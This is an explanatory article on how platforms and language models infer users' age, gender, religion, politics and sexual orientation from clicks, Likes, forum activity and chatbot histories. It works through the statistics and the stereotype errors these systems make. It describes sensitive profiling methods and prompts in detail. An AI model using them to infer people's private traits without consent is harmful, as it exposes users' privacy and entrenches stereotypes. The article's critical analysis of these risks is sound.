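# Inferring Users' Demographic Groups from Platform Behaviour, and the Stereotype Risks of Audience Profiling

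## What is an audience profile, and who makes one?

An audience profile is a summary of a group of people by the interests, habits or traits that someone attributes to them. It can be a phrase, such as "women aged 25 to 34 who like running and vegetarian cooking", or a longer document, such as a market researcher's report on what teenagers watch. Profiles are made mostly from engagement data, which are records of what people like, follow, watch, search for, buy or type into a chatbot on a platform. These records rarely include a person's age, gender, ethnicity, income or politics, so companies guess. An inferred attribute is a characteristic that a system guesses and the person has not stated. Many audience profiles are based on thousands or millions of these guesses about individuals, and mistakes in the guesses carry over into the description of the group.

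### Declared, observed and inferred data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, sorts the data used to target social media users by source. Its guidelines on the subject, cited here in Danish as *Retningslinjer 8/2020 vedrørende målretning mod brugere af sociale medier* (2021), distinguish provided, observed and inferred data. Provided, or declared, data are what users type into a form or a profile. Observed data come from their use of a service or a device. Inferred data are conclusions that a company draws from provided or observed data.

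Walter, an invented user, is 61 and opens an account on a video platform. He declares only a nickname, "woolgatherer", and a language, English, and leaves age and gender blank. On Monday he searches for toddler-size diapers. Over the next two days he watches four knitting tutorials to the end, and on Thursday he likes a recipe for lentil soup and swipes away a football clip after two seconds. On Saturday a compilation of nursery rhymes plays from his account for forty minutes. The platform logs the time and duration of each event, and this log is the observed data.

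The platform uses the log to list interest categories, which are labels for topics a user seems to care about: knitting, home cooking, children's music, parents of toddlers. It then compares Walter's week with the habits of users who stated their age and gender, and guesses that "woolgatherer" is a woman between 25 and 34.

Walter does like knitting and soup, but the diapers and nursery rhymes were for his granddaughter, who visits on Saturdays. The errors start before anyone guesses at demographics, because an "interest" is already an inference. The platform recorded only that a video played. It inferred that Walter enjoyed the video, and its guess about his age builds on that inference.

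Google describes both steps on its help pages. The diaper search comes from its *Frequently asked questions*, where Google estimates from the search that the person wants other products meant for "Parents of toddlers". This works well enough for selling diapers, even to Walter, who does buy them, but it misleads anyone who reads the label literally. Google also tells website owners that it may put a user in the "female" category if the sites they visit have mostly female visitors. If 60% of those visitors are women and Google has no other information, the label is wrong for the other 40%. Users can see the layers because Google lists account details, such as gender and age range, separately from the activity and categories it uses for ads. An earlier version of the FAQ page said, "Sometimes our estimates are wrong".

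### Who makes profiles, and what for

Platforms are the obvious makers of audience profiles because they hold the records of what users do. The FTC (2024), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered nine companies, including Meta, YouTube, Reddit, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to describe their data practices from 2019 and 2020. Many combined information that users entered with data they collected passively, inferred, or bought from data brokers, which are firms that trade in personal records. The purchased data included household income, location and interests. The companies used the combined data to recommend content, rank search results, choose ads and infer more about people. According to TRT World's account of the study, most of the nine collected or guessed users' age and gender, and some also gathered income, education and family status. These practices are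 now several years old, and the agency complained that many companies gave partial answers and often could not list all the data they held.

What a company infers depends partly on what it chooses to look for. Bedoya, an FTC commissioner at the time of the study, pointed out that some companies inferred age ranges only above 13, so their systems could supposedly identify a user of 13 or 14 but never one of 12.

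Platforms use profiles to sell advertising and to decide what to show users next. Deciding what to show is hardest with new users, who have no history. Advertisers choose from the categories a platform offers. Google gives the example of a roofing service that wants to reach homeowners and not renters. Such targeting is based on what the EDPB calls an assumption, that the better a message fits its recipients, the more of them respond and the better the return on the campaign. Google says it does not show ads based on race, religion, sexual orientation or health, but that list does not include age or gender.

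Market researchers also make profiles, to learn who buys a product and what else those people like. Social scientists use them to study groups on platforms where nobody has filled in a questionnaire. A health department may want to know which residents a vaccination campaign is missing and how to word the next one, and political parties try to fit their messages to the concerns of particular voters.

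Chatbot makers have recently joined them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers and more than 1 billion people using the chatbot each week. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans and are based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation. Although matching an ad to a question about kitchen tiles requires no guess about the person, a topic can be a proxy, a feature that stands in for a group characteristic because the two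 are correlated. An ad shown after questions about menopause will reach mostly middle-aged women, whether or not anyone records their age or sex.

### Grundy, MySpace and Facebook

The method predates the web. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, the computer scientist Elaine Rich (1979) described a way for a program to form a picture of its user from very little information. She based it on something people do all the time. When they learn that someone is a judge, for example, they assume the person is over forty, well educated and fairly affluent until they hear otherwise. Rich called such a set of default traits a stereotype, using the word as a neutral technical term.

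Her program, Grundy, acted as a librarian and recommended novels. It asked users to describe themselves in a few single words. A word it recognised could activate a trigger, a rule that assigned the user to a stereotype with a confidence rating of up to 1,000. The stereotype then filled in traits, each with its own rating. SPORTS-PERSON, for instance, included the highest possible taste for thrills, the lowest possible taste for romance and a slightly below-average education. Grundy put a user who reported not watching television in a category of people likely to be educated and serious, with a rating of 800, though Rich noted beside the rule that perhaps the user just couldn't afford a set. When stereotypes had different values for a trait on a numerical scale, Grundy took an average weighted by their ratings.

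In a sample session, Grundy assigned a user named John Greene to the MAN stereotype because of his first name. He described himself as "jewish", among other words, and from this Grundy inferred that he had liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. It suggested a novel about a girl who enters a convent and backs out just before her final vows. When he rejected the book, Grundy went through its reasons one at a time, including the romance and the politics, until he said that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God, and it corrected that entry. Rich thought the guess was fair because people who mention a religious group are often interested in religion, but she conceded that the word may refer to an ethnic group instead.

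Rich then watched 23 people use the program. When Grundy used its model of them, they said they might like 102 of 141 suggested books (72%), compared with 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. The gain is sizeable, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the stereotypes. In the random condition, Grundy also chose at random which features of a book to describe, so people heard a worse sales pitch. Rich also didn't test Grundy using only what people had directly told it. In a companion paper, *Building and Exploiting User Models*, Rich (1979) called stereotypes "inherently imperfect" but still useful.

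The first stereotypes came largely from Rich's own assumptions, because she had almost no data, and Grundy adjusted them as users reacted. The MAN stereotype initially included a strong taste for suspense and very fast plots. Both values fell considerably during the test, because the men who used Grundy were intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics. The adjusted stereotype described Grundy's users more accurately, though perhaps at the expense of accuracy about American men in general.

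Social networks began selling audiences by interest in 2007. That July, MySpace, then the largest of them, launched a system named HyperTargeting. According to ClickZ's *MySpace Slices Audience for Ad Targeting and Higher CPMs*, 50 trial advertisers could choose from 10 categories, such as travel and personal finance, and MySpace soon divided these into more than 100 segments, the smaller of which had around 100,000 users each. With 60 billion page views a month, MySpace had so much advertising space that it often sold the space cheaply, and it expected to charge more for narrower segments.

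MySpace built its segments from what users wrote on their own profiles and presented this as a strength. The company argued that behaviour predicts less well than self-disclosure, because people may visit a site "for the purpose of shopping for someone else". Walter's diapers are an example, but MySpace had a product to sell and gave no figures. Its segments also involved some guesswork. Internet News' *MySpace, Others, Showcase Targeted Web Advertising* (2007) reported that Adam Bain, an executive at MySpace's parent company, told Reuters the system could recognise a Tom Cruise fan who never mentioned the actor, because it had data on which films he was in. But many people can list several of an actor's films without being fans.

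A day after that report, Facebook (2007) launched its own advertising system. It included Insights, a free tool that gave any business with a page on the site a demographic breakdown of its fans, so a local shop could now see an audience profile without commissioning one.

### From interests to a group, and from a group to interests

Grundy's two kinds of rule work in opposite directions, which people often confuse. A trigger goes from behaviour to a group, for example that someone who doesn't watch television is probably educated. A stereotype goes from a group to its traits, for example that an educated person probably likes literary novels. Today's platforms do both when they guess a user's gender from clicks and tell advertisers what women are interested in. Evidence that an inference is reliable in one direction does not show that it is reliable in the other, as an example with invented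 numbers illustrates.

Suppose a platform tests a simple rule on 1,000 users. It labels everyone who searched for toddler diapers a "parent of a toddler", then finds out which users actually are.

| | Parents of toddlers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for diapers (label) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Did not search (no label) | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 parents of toddlers, 40 searched for diapers, so "Parents of toddlers search for diapers" is a sound generalisation, true of 80% of them. But only 40 of the 100 people who searched are parents of toddlers. The other 60 include grandparents, babysitters and people buying presents. Anyone who takes the 80% as the chance that a searcher is the parent of a toddler doubles the correct figure, which is 40%.

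The usual measures of a guessing system are calculated from counts like these. The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all users whom the rule gets right, with or without a label, here 40 plus 890 in 1,000, or 93%. A rule that labels nobody would score 95%, so high accuracy can be misleading whenever a trait is rare.

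Precision is the share of people with the label who have the trait, here 40%. Recall is the share of people with the trait who get the label, here 80%. So precision measures how likely someone who shows the behaviour is to belong to the group, and recall measures how likely a group member is to show the behaviour. A report that gives only one of them is incomplete. Rich, for example, listed ten users whom Grundy's stereotypes had marked as interested in the conflict between art and science. Nine of them were, a precision of 90% (the tenth fitted three of the stereotypes that predicted the interest but said no). Her list leaves out users who had the interest but whom Grundy missed, so the recall is unknown.

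The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.53. The score is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall cannot make up for very poor precision.

Most systems give each user a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which a label such as "parent" applies. A lower cut-off identifies more parents but also mislabels more non-parents. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all cut-offs. The curve plots the share of parents correctly labelled against the share of non-parents mislabelled as the cut-off changes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen parent has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-parent, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

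A rule can have an AUC of 0.87 even when far fewer than 87% of its labels are right. If the diaper rule is treated as a score of one for searchers and zero for everyone else, its AUC is almost exactly 0.87, but 60 of the 100 labels it assigns are wrong.

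## How does a system work out a person's group from what they click?

Systems that guess a person's demographic group combine many weak clues, because most online behaviour is only slightly more common in one group than in another. Plenty of men watch knitting tutorials, for example, so watching one is only weak evidence that a user is a woman. A search for diapers is an unusually strong clue. The systems differ mainly in how they combine clues and where they get examples of people whose group is already known.

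### Combining clues with Bayes' rule

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a behaviour is in one group than in a comparison group. In the diaper example, 80% of parents of toddlers made the search, and so did 60 of the 950 other users, or about 6.3%. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 6.3, or about 12.7. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, tells a guesser how to use this number:

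odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Without search data, the odds that a user is the parent of a toddler are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 12.7 gives odds of 2 to 3, which matches the 40 parents and 60 other people who searched.

Suppose that half of a platform's users are women and that an interest is 1.5 times as common among women as among men. Of the users with that interest, 60% are women and 40% are men. If a user has eight such interests, and they are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. The odds that the user is a woman are then about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%.

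| Interests with a ratio of 1.5 | Probability if the group is half of all users | Probability if the group is 5% of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 11% |
| 4 | 84% | 21% |
| 8 | 96% | 57% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the base rate. Eight clues that make membership almost certain for a group that is half the population make it only slightly more likely than not for a group that is one in twenty. Clues can also cancel out, because an interest that is 1.5 times as common among men divides the odds that the person is a woman by 1.5. The rule works for any kind of evidence, and some researchers use it to guess ethnicity from a surname and an address.

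The multiplication is only valid if the clues are independent within each group. For example, women who follow a running magazine would have to be no more likely than other women to follow a marathon, and the same would have to be true of men. Real interests are rarely independent. In the extreme case, where everyone who has one of the eight interests also has the other seven, the eight contain no more information than one, and the correct probability is 60%. If they come in two independent bundles of four, it is 69%. A program that assumes all eight are independent calculates 96% in both cases.

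Walter clicks on diapers and nursery rhymes because his granddaughter visits. A platform that counts these as two separate clues will give its wrong guess about him a higher probability.

Overlap usually distorts the percentages more than the ranking. A user with eight interests that lean female may well be more likely to be a woman than a user with two, even if 96% is far too high. A program can therefore have a good AUC, which depends only on how it ranks people, while greatly overstating how likely each guess is to be right.

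### The Facebook Likes study of 2013

One remedy is to merge overlapping interests before guessing anything about a person. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) did this with Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. The data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who used a Facebook app called myPersonality.

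They first built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell contained 1 if the volunteer had liked that item and 0 if not. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells contained a 1.

They then shrank the table with singular-value decomposition, a linear algebra technique that replaced the 55,814 columns with 100 components. Each component is a weighted mixture of Likes that tend to occur together. If the same people like eight pages about running, those pages mostly contribute to the same few components and no longer count as eight separate clues. Each volunteer now had 100 scores instead of a long row of ones and zeros.

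The last step was regression, which finds a weight for each score so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the known answer. For age, the formula was:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The Cs are a volunteer's scores and the βs are the weights. For traits with two values, such as gender, logistic regression converts the sum into a probability. Kosinski and colleagues fitted the weights on nine tenths of the volunteers, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. For traits with fewer labelled volunteers, such as sexual orientation, they used only 30 components.

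| Trait | Source of the label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Inspection of profile pictures | 0.95 |
| Male or female | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or straight (women) | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 |
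| Parents together until the user was 21 | Online survey | 0.60 |

Scores for predicting relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes fell between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 10 years, so the typical error was still six or seven years.

The paper says its model, with an AUC of 0.88, correctly tells gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay and one straight man, and as with the diaper rule, a far smaller share of the men labelled gay may be gay. Among the men in the study whose orientation was known, 4.3% were gay. With an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off could find roughly 80% of the gay men while mislabelling 20% of the straight men. Out of 1,000 men, it would label 34 gay men and 191 straight men as gay, so only about 15% of those labels would be right.

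The predictions depended little on Likes that named the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicit pages such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The model relied on popular pages that were only moderately informative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, so avoiding every page about sexuality would have given a user little protection. Some links had no obvious explanation. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score. Such a link could easily disappear in another year or country, and the regression provides no evidence that it would last.

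A single Like, picked at random, was enough to make guesses somewhat better than chance, and each additional Like improved the guesses less than the one before. The median volunteer had 68 Likes.

### Where the known answers come from

A regression model has to be trained on people whose group is already recorded, and its predictions can only be as good as those records. Kosinski and colleagues' labels for ethnicity were judgements about photographs. Volkova, Bachrach and Van Durme used outsiders' impressions for every trait in *Mining User Interests to Predict Perceived Psycho-Demographic Traits on Twitter*. Paid online workers looked at each Twitter profile and gave their opinion of the owner's gender, age, income, politics and other traits. The study measured each user's interests by sorting the popular accounts they followed into 26 categories, such as sports, music and government.

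The workers often disagreed. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.81 for gender, 0.37 for age, 0.21 for income and 0.06 for politics, which is barely better than chance. Volkova and colleagues called these "perceived" traits. A system trained on such labels learns which interests make someone look conservative to a stranger.

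Asking people directly is better but costs more. For *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (2017), Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues had a marketing company recruit a sample of 7,633 Americans that closely matched the census. The participants filled in questionnaires and shared a month of web browsing or phone use. The researchers' models predicted demographic traits well and moral values less well.

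Many users of Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, give their age and gender unprompted while telling a story. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, searched posts and comments from 2016 to 2020 for patterns such as "F27" next to "I" or "my", and for phrases such as "I'm a democrat". They found more than 850,000 declarations of age, gender or political party, though only about 6,000 concerned party. They converted ages to years of birth, which don't change, and dropped the roughly 4% of users who contradicted themselves.

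They used participation in the 10,000 most popular forums as evidence and ignored what people wrote there. Their preferred model is naive Bayes, the calculation from the start of this section applied on a large scale ("naive" refers to the assumption of independence). For each forum, the program calculates the share of women's posts and comments that went there and the share of men's, then divides one by the other to get the forum's likelihood ratio. It adds one to every count first, because otherwise it would give anyone who posted in a forum where no labelled woman had posted a zero probability of being a woman. It then multiplies together the ratios for everything a user has posted.

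Naive Bayes, though simple, outperformed a widely used older method that places forums on a scale between pairs of hand-picked "opposite" forums. Its AUC was 0.80 for gender, 0.74 for whether a user was born before or after the median year, and 0.71 for party, compared with 0.67, 0.63 and 0.67 for the older method. Naive Bayes also lets researchers see which forums influence its predictions. These included SkincareAddiction and buildapc, a forum about assembling computers, for gender, and teenagers and Minecraft for year of birth.

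The program is still overconfident, however, because many popular forums share the same users and it treats every comment as independent evidence. One comment in each of eight equally informative forums counts no more than eight comments in one forum, even if those eight were all part of a single argument.

Cinus and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the scores with isotonic regression. This method uses labelled users to replace each score with the share of users at that score who belong to the group, and it never gives a higher score a lower percentage. If only 70% of the users with a score of 0.99 are women, 0.99 becomes 70%. Calibration makes the percentages more accurate, but it leaves users in essentially the same order, so the system gets no better at telling group members from other users.

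### Guessing about one person and about a population

A researcher who wants to know how many women use a forum doesn't need to know which users they are. Simply counting the labels can still give a badly wrong total. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of women as women, but also 30% of men. In a forum with 200 women and 800 men, it will assign the label "woman" to 160 women and 240 men, and the forum will appear to be 40% female. Someone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

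(40% − 30%) ÷ (80% − 30%) = 20%

The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which of the 400 labels are wrong. It also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in this forum as in the group where the researchers measured those rates.

With this type of correction, naive Bayes missed the true share by an average of 11 percentage points for gender, 14 for year of birth and 18 for party. The older method missed by 48 points for gender when it only counted its labels. A researcher who answered "half" every time should have come closer than naive Bayes on gender, because the test groups had roughly the same mix as the whole dataset, which was 51% male. Cinus and colleagues are therefore generous in considering their errors low.

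Calibrated scores also allow a margin of error. If 1,000 users each have a 70% chance of being women, the best estimate is 700 women, and random variation alone will rarely put the actual number more than about 30 away from that. But guessing "woman" for any one of them will be wrong three times in ten. The margin is valid only if 70% is the right figure for these users, and people who announce their age and gender may differ from people who don't. Cinus and colleagues note that the declared labels tend to come from a narrower range of forums.

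### Lookalike audiences

Advertisers often don't need labels. The owner of a knitting shop can upload a list of her customers and ask a platform to find more people like them. Facebook introduced this service in 2013 as Lookalike Audiences, and other platforms followed.

*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which starts with a list of example users, called a seed, and searches for similar users in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a person's behaviour, so people who behave alike have similar numbers. The 100 scores in the Facebook study were an early example of an embedding. Behaviour differs by age and gender, so if most of the shop's customers are women over 50, many of their nearest neighbours will be too, even though nobody named that group.

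The settlement of a housing discrimination lawsuit let researchers test this. In 2019, Facebook agreed that for housing, job and credit ads it would make a version of the tool that ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared this version, Special Ad Audiences, with the original. The researchers took lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, varied the share of men, and had both tools build an audience from each list. Then they ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to each audience and checked who saw it.

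When the list contained only men, over 99% of the people who saw the ad through the original tool were men, and the figure was still over 95% with the version that ignored gender. With that same version, an all-female list produced an audience that was 91% female. The pattern was similar for age. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 led to audiences with an average age of about 22, and lists of voters over 65 led to averages between 57 and 63.

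These figures also reflect ad delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible users see an ad. A list that was half male led to an audience that was about 70% male. But the audience's share of men rose with the list's share as the lists went from no men to only men, which delivery alone can't explain.

The evidence on race is weaker because Facebook did not report users' race. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead estimated the overlap between the new audiences and large lists of North Carolina voters whose race they knew. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters included about 62% of the large Black list and 12% of the large white list. Most members of the audience were on neither list, so the researchers call this result suggestive. The skew by political party was smaller.

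The researchers also acted as an employer looking for more people like its current staff, using Facebook's employees as the seed. The job ad's audience was 88% male, compared with 54% for a seed of random Americans. The researchers don't think Facebook built the tool incorrectly. Removing gender from the inputs changes little when hundreds of other inputs are proxies for it.

Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon have found a way to name these patterns. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each embedding down into a few patterns from a large set. One shopper might be 70% "dog lover" and 30% "new parent". A language model names each pattern based on the histories of users who show it strongly. Anyone can then search for an audience in plain English, without a seed.

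Kozaczuk and colleagues tested their method on the purchases of 5,027 Americans. When they searched for people who had recently had a child or moved house, the top-ranked users were on average 5.3 times as likely as others in the data to have reported the event. That is a large gain, but if 5% of users had moved, about three in four of those top-ranked users would not have moved. The researchers warn that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, but add that it also lets a company delete a pattern once the pattern has been named, which is impossible with an ordinary embedding.

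### Language models that write profiles

Language models can produce a user's whole profile at once, with reasons. *CONF-PROFILE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at ByteDance for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The model receives phrases that summarise the videos a user has watched, searched for and posted, along with the user's region, signature, and stated age and gender. It infers six attributes: age, gender, industry, occupation, education and life stage. For each, it gives a paragraph of evidence, a label and a confidence score.

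The published prompt contains some sensible precautions. It tells the model to cross-check what users say about themselves, and not to assume that people are married, have children or have a job just because of their age. The model must answer "NA" if there isn't enough evidence. Other rules in the prompt build in assumptions about people.

The rules on education are the clearest case. The criteria for the lowest level, junior high school or below, are a "focus on basic life needs, low-skill work, no further education evidence". An interest in vocational training suggests senior high school, searches "requiring higher understanding" suggest a degree, and academic or technical interests suggest a postgraduate degree. A professor who uses Douyin only for recipes and plumbing tips would therefore fit the criteria for the lowest level. Counting "no further education evidence" as a sign of low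 education also conflicts with the refusal rule, which would require "NA" when evidence is missing.

The prompt for inferring occupation includes instructions to look for professional terms in what people watch and search for, separate hobbies from jobs, and consider where people live. Location acts as a local base rate, which will improve guesses on average but will also skew them towards common local jobs for people whose work is unusual in their area. The model must then choose a single occupation from a list that includes "Student", "Retiree" and "Homemaker", so it can't label a retired teacher who drives a taxi as both retired and working.

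The rule against assuming too much from age doesn't stop the model from inferring age from family life. In one of the published examples, it supports an age of 24 to 30 on the grounds that the user's searches about small children fit early parenthood. It would infer Walter's age the same way. The list of life stages runs from "Single" through marriage and pregnancy to parents of adult children. It has no category for divorced or widowed people, and a single parent must be classed as either single or a parent. Xuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba make a similar assumption in *UserGPT Technical Report*, where they give "unmarried" together with "having children" as an example of a logically inconsistent profile.

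Some assumptions come from the language model itself rather than from the prompt, which has no rule that mentions cars, games or mothers. The user in that example sold goods through the app and had stated that he was male. The model answered "female" with the highest confidence, citing videos about mothers and daughters, searches about parenting, and a signature that "aligns with female user habits". Li and colleagues present this as a successful correction of an unreliable entry. It may be one, but the evidence would also fit a father with an online shop, and they offer no independent check. In the other example, the model took car models and items from a shooting game as signs that the user was a man.

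Training can reinforce a model's assumptions about demographic groups. Li and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, profile each of 10,000 users ten times, then took a vote weighted by confidence. If six answers are "female" with a confidence of 2 and four are "male" with a confidence of 5, "male" wins by 20 to 12. They trained a smaller model on the winning answers, then trained it further on another 10,000 users by rewarding answers that matched its own weighted votes. Voting removes random errors, but not an assumption that shapes all ten answers. They used questionnaire answers from 1,000 users only for testing, where F1 scores ranged from 0.96 for gender to 0.58 for life stage.

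Li and colleagues call their confidence scores calibrated, but they use the word differently from Cinus and colleagues. They divided the vote totals into five bands with about the same number of answers in each, so a score of 5 places an answer in the top fifth by vote total but doesn't give its probability of being right. In the test, labels with a score of 5 were right 98% of the time for gender and 52% of the time for life stage. Keeping only those labels raised average precision from 65% to 77% but lowered recall from 85% to 30%.

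Other systems are designed to give an answer every time. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system for inferring sensitive attributes, describes the model as an "expert online profiling investigator" and tells it to make its best guess even from weak cues. The prompt lists education, income, age and household routines as legitimate evidence of occupation. Even with only the ads from a browsing session, a language model picked the right party preference 35% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, according to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025).

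Even accurate records can mislead a model that reads them literally. Xuan and colleagues point out that sellers fill product titles with words that attract customers, such as "wet wipes for pregnant women" or "student desk lamp", and that a language model may infer the buyer is pregnant or a student. Their system, UserGPT, first uses a smaller model to remove such words from the titles.

Xuan and colleagues trained UserGPT on simulated shopping histories because real ones that cover many years and platforms are hard to get. Their program invents a person, with an age, a personality and a stage of life, and then generates purchases and trips that suit that person. It adds misclicks and shared accounts for realism. But UserGPT may partly be learning assumptions built into the simulator about what a student or a young mother buys. Their test uses data from the same simulation, so it can't show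 whether real students and young mothers buy those things.

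## How accurate are the guesses, and whom do they get wrong?

Systems usually guess gender best and have more trouble with age. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, reviewed 91 studies of social media and blogs. Accuracy for gender averaged 83% across the 53 studies that reported it. Age predictions were worse when studies used more age groups, with an average F1 score of 0.91 for two groups and 0.71 for four.

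As the diaper rule showed, an accuracy figure means little without a simple baseline, such as guessing the largest group every time. Several recent results look much weaker when compared with this baseline, and the errors often involve people outside the largest group.

### ChatGPT histories without the obvious clues

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a chatbot history reveals about people after their statements about themselves are removed. Their final sample was 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories and whose age, gender and country the researchers knew. The participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries.

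A language model classed 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the uncleaned histories as containing personal information, most often about work or study. The median user had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history. The 34.5% figure is probably too high, because the prompt instructed the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were mainly about age, and 0.3% about gender.

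Zaman and Garimella then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, filter out messages in which users identified themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. The same model read the remaining messages, guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country, and briefly explained its guesses. For comparison, the researchers also scored a baseline that always guesses the largest group and XGBoost, a conventional program they trained on word counts, writing style and topics. The scores are weighted F1, an average across groups in which larger groups count for more.

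| Trait | Language model | Conventional program | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The score for country is the most impressive and the easiest to explain. The filter removed remarks such as "As an Indian", but Brazilians still wrote in Portuguese, and the researchers credit this for much of the model's success with Brazil. For age, the language model was hardly better than the conventional program.

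These averages hide large differences between groups. The model correctly classified 89% of the men but only 181 of the 360 women. It classified 165 of the women as men and gave no usable answer for the other 14. It gave the correct age group for 69% of people aged 18 to 24, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed 95% of Indians in the right country but only 53% of Pakistanis.

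Giving the model more messages barely improved its accuracy for women. It correctly identified 46% of them from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from the full history. Zaman and Garimella emphasise that correct guesses about gender typically settled within the first 5% of a history, but this speed is weak evidence that the model was detecting gender from the messages, because a program that labels every user a man until something suggests otherwise will be right about men immediately. Correct guesses did take longer to settle for women, at an average of 37% of a history compared with 21% for men.

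The researchers also read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics, such as Linux or finance, with men, and technical skill with people in the United States or Britain. It associated fluent English with Americans when the text contained no local slang or mention of local currency. It also associated up-to-date interests with young people, so it put users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in a younger bracket.

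The reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. But the errors fit the stereotypes about men and young people. The model mistook 46% of the women for men and only 8% of the men for women.

The assumption about English is harder to judge. Nobody in the study lived in the United States, so all 98 guesses of "United States" were wrong, but the same guess about a fluent English speaker would often be right among ChatGPT users worldwide. The prompt left out the fact that the participants came from only four countries, so the model may have relied on a base rate that was badly wrong for this group.

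Some passages in the paper also overstate this error, saying that the model mistook a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. The model did get that many wrong, about 140 people, but it guessed the United States or Britain only 113 times in the whole sample. It also wrongly placed about 60 people in India.

Zaman and Garimella's main conclusion holds despite these problems. A male programmer who fits the model's assumptions loses some privacy, because the model correctly infers his gender from messages that never mention it. The model also labels a female programmer "male", which is wrong, and nobody who sees only the label can tell whether it is correct.

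### Search and video histories

Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google and YouTube histories, which let the researchers compare ChatGPT data with these older kinds of record. They also answered questions about their religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election. The table gives weighted F1 scores for the same model.

| Trait | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | ChatGPT |
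|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Vote | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

No source was best for everything, and some of the differences are tiny. The model correctly identified 23 of the 38 women from Google searches and 20 from ChatGPT data. The high scores for gender mostly reflect the 174 men. The model did not place any of the 18 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, whichever of the four sources it used.

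The religion scores also need a baseline. About four in five Indians are Hindu. If the 212 participants had a similar mix, always answering "Hindu" would score about 0.71, as high as the model scored from ChatGPT histories. YouTube searches probably do add information about religion, because people search for particular prayers and rituals by name.

Watch history was the weakest source for five of the six traits. Zaman and Garimella attribute this to passive viewing and to several members of a household using one account. Walter's Saturday nursery rhymes are an example of this noise, whereas people search only when they want something.

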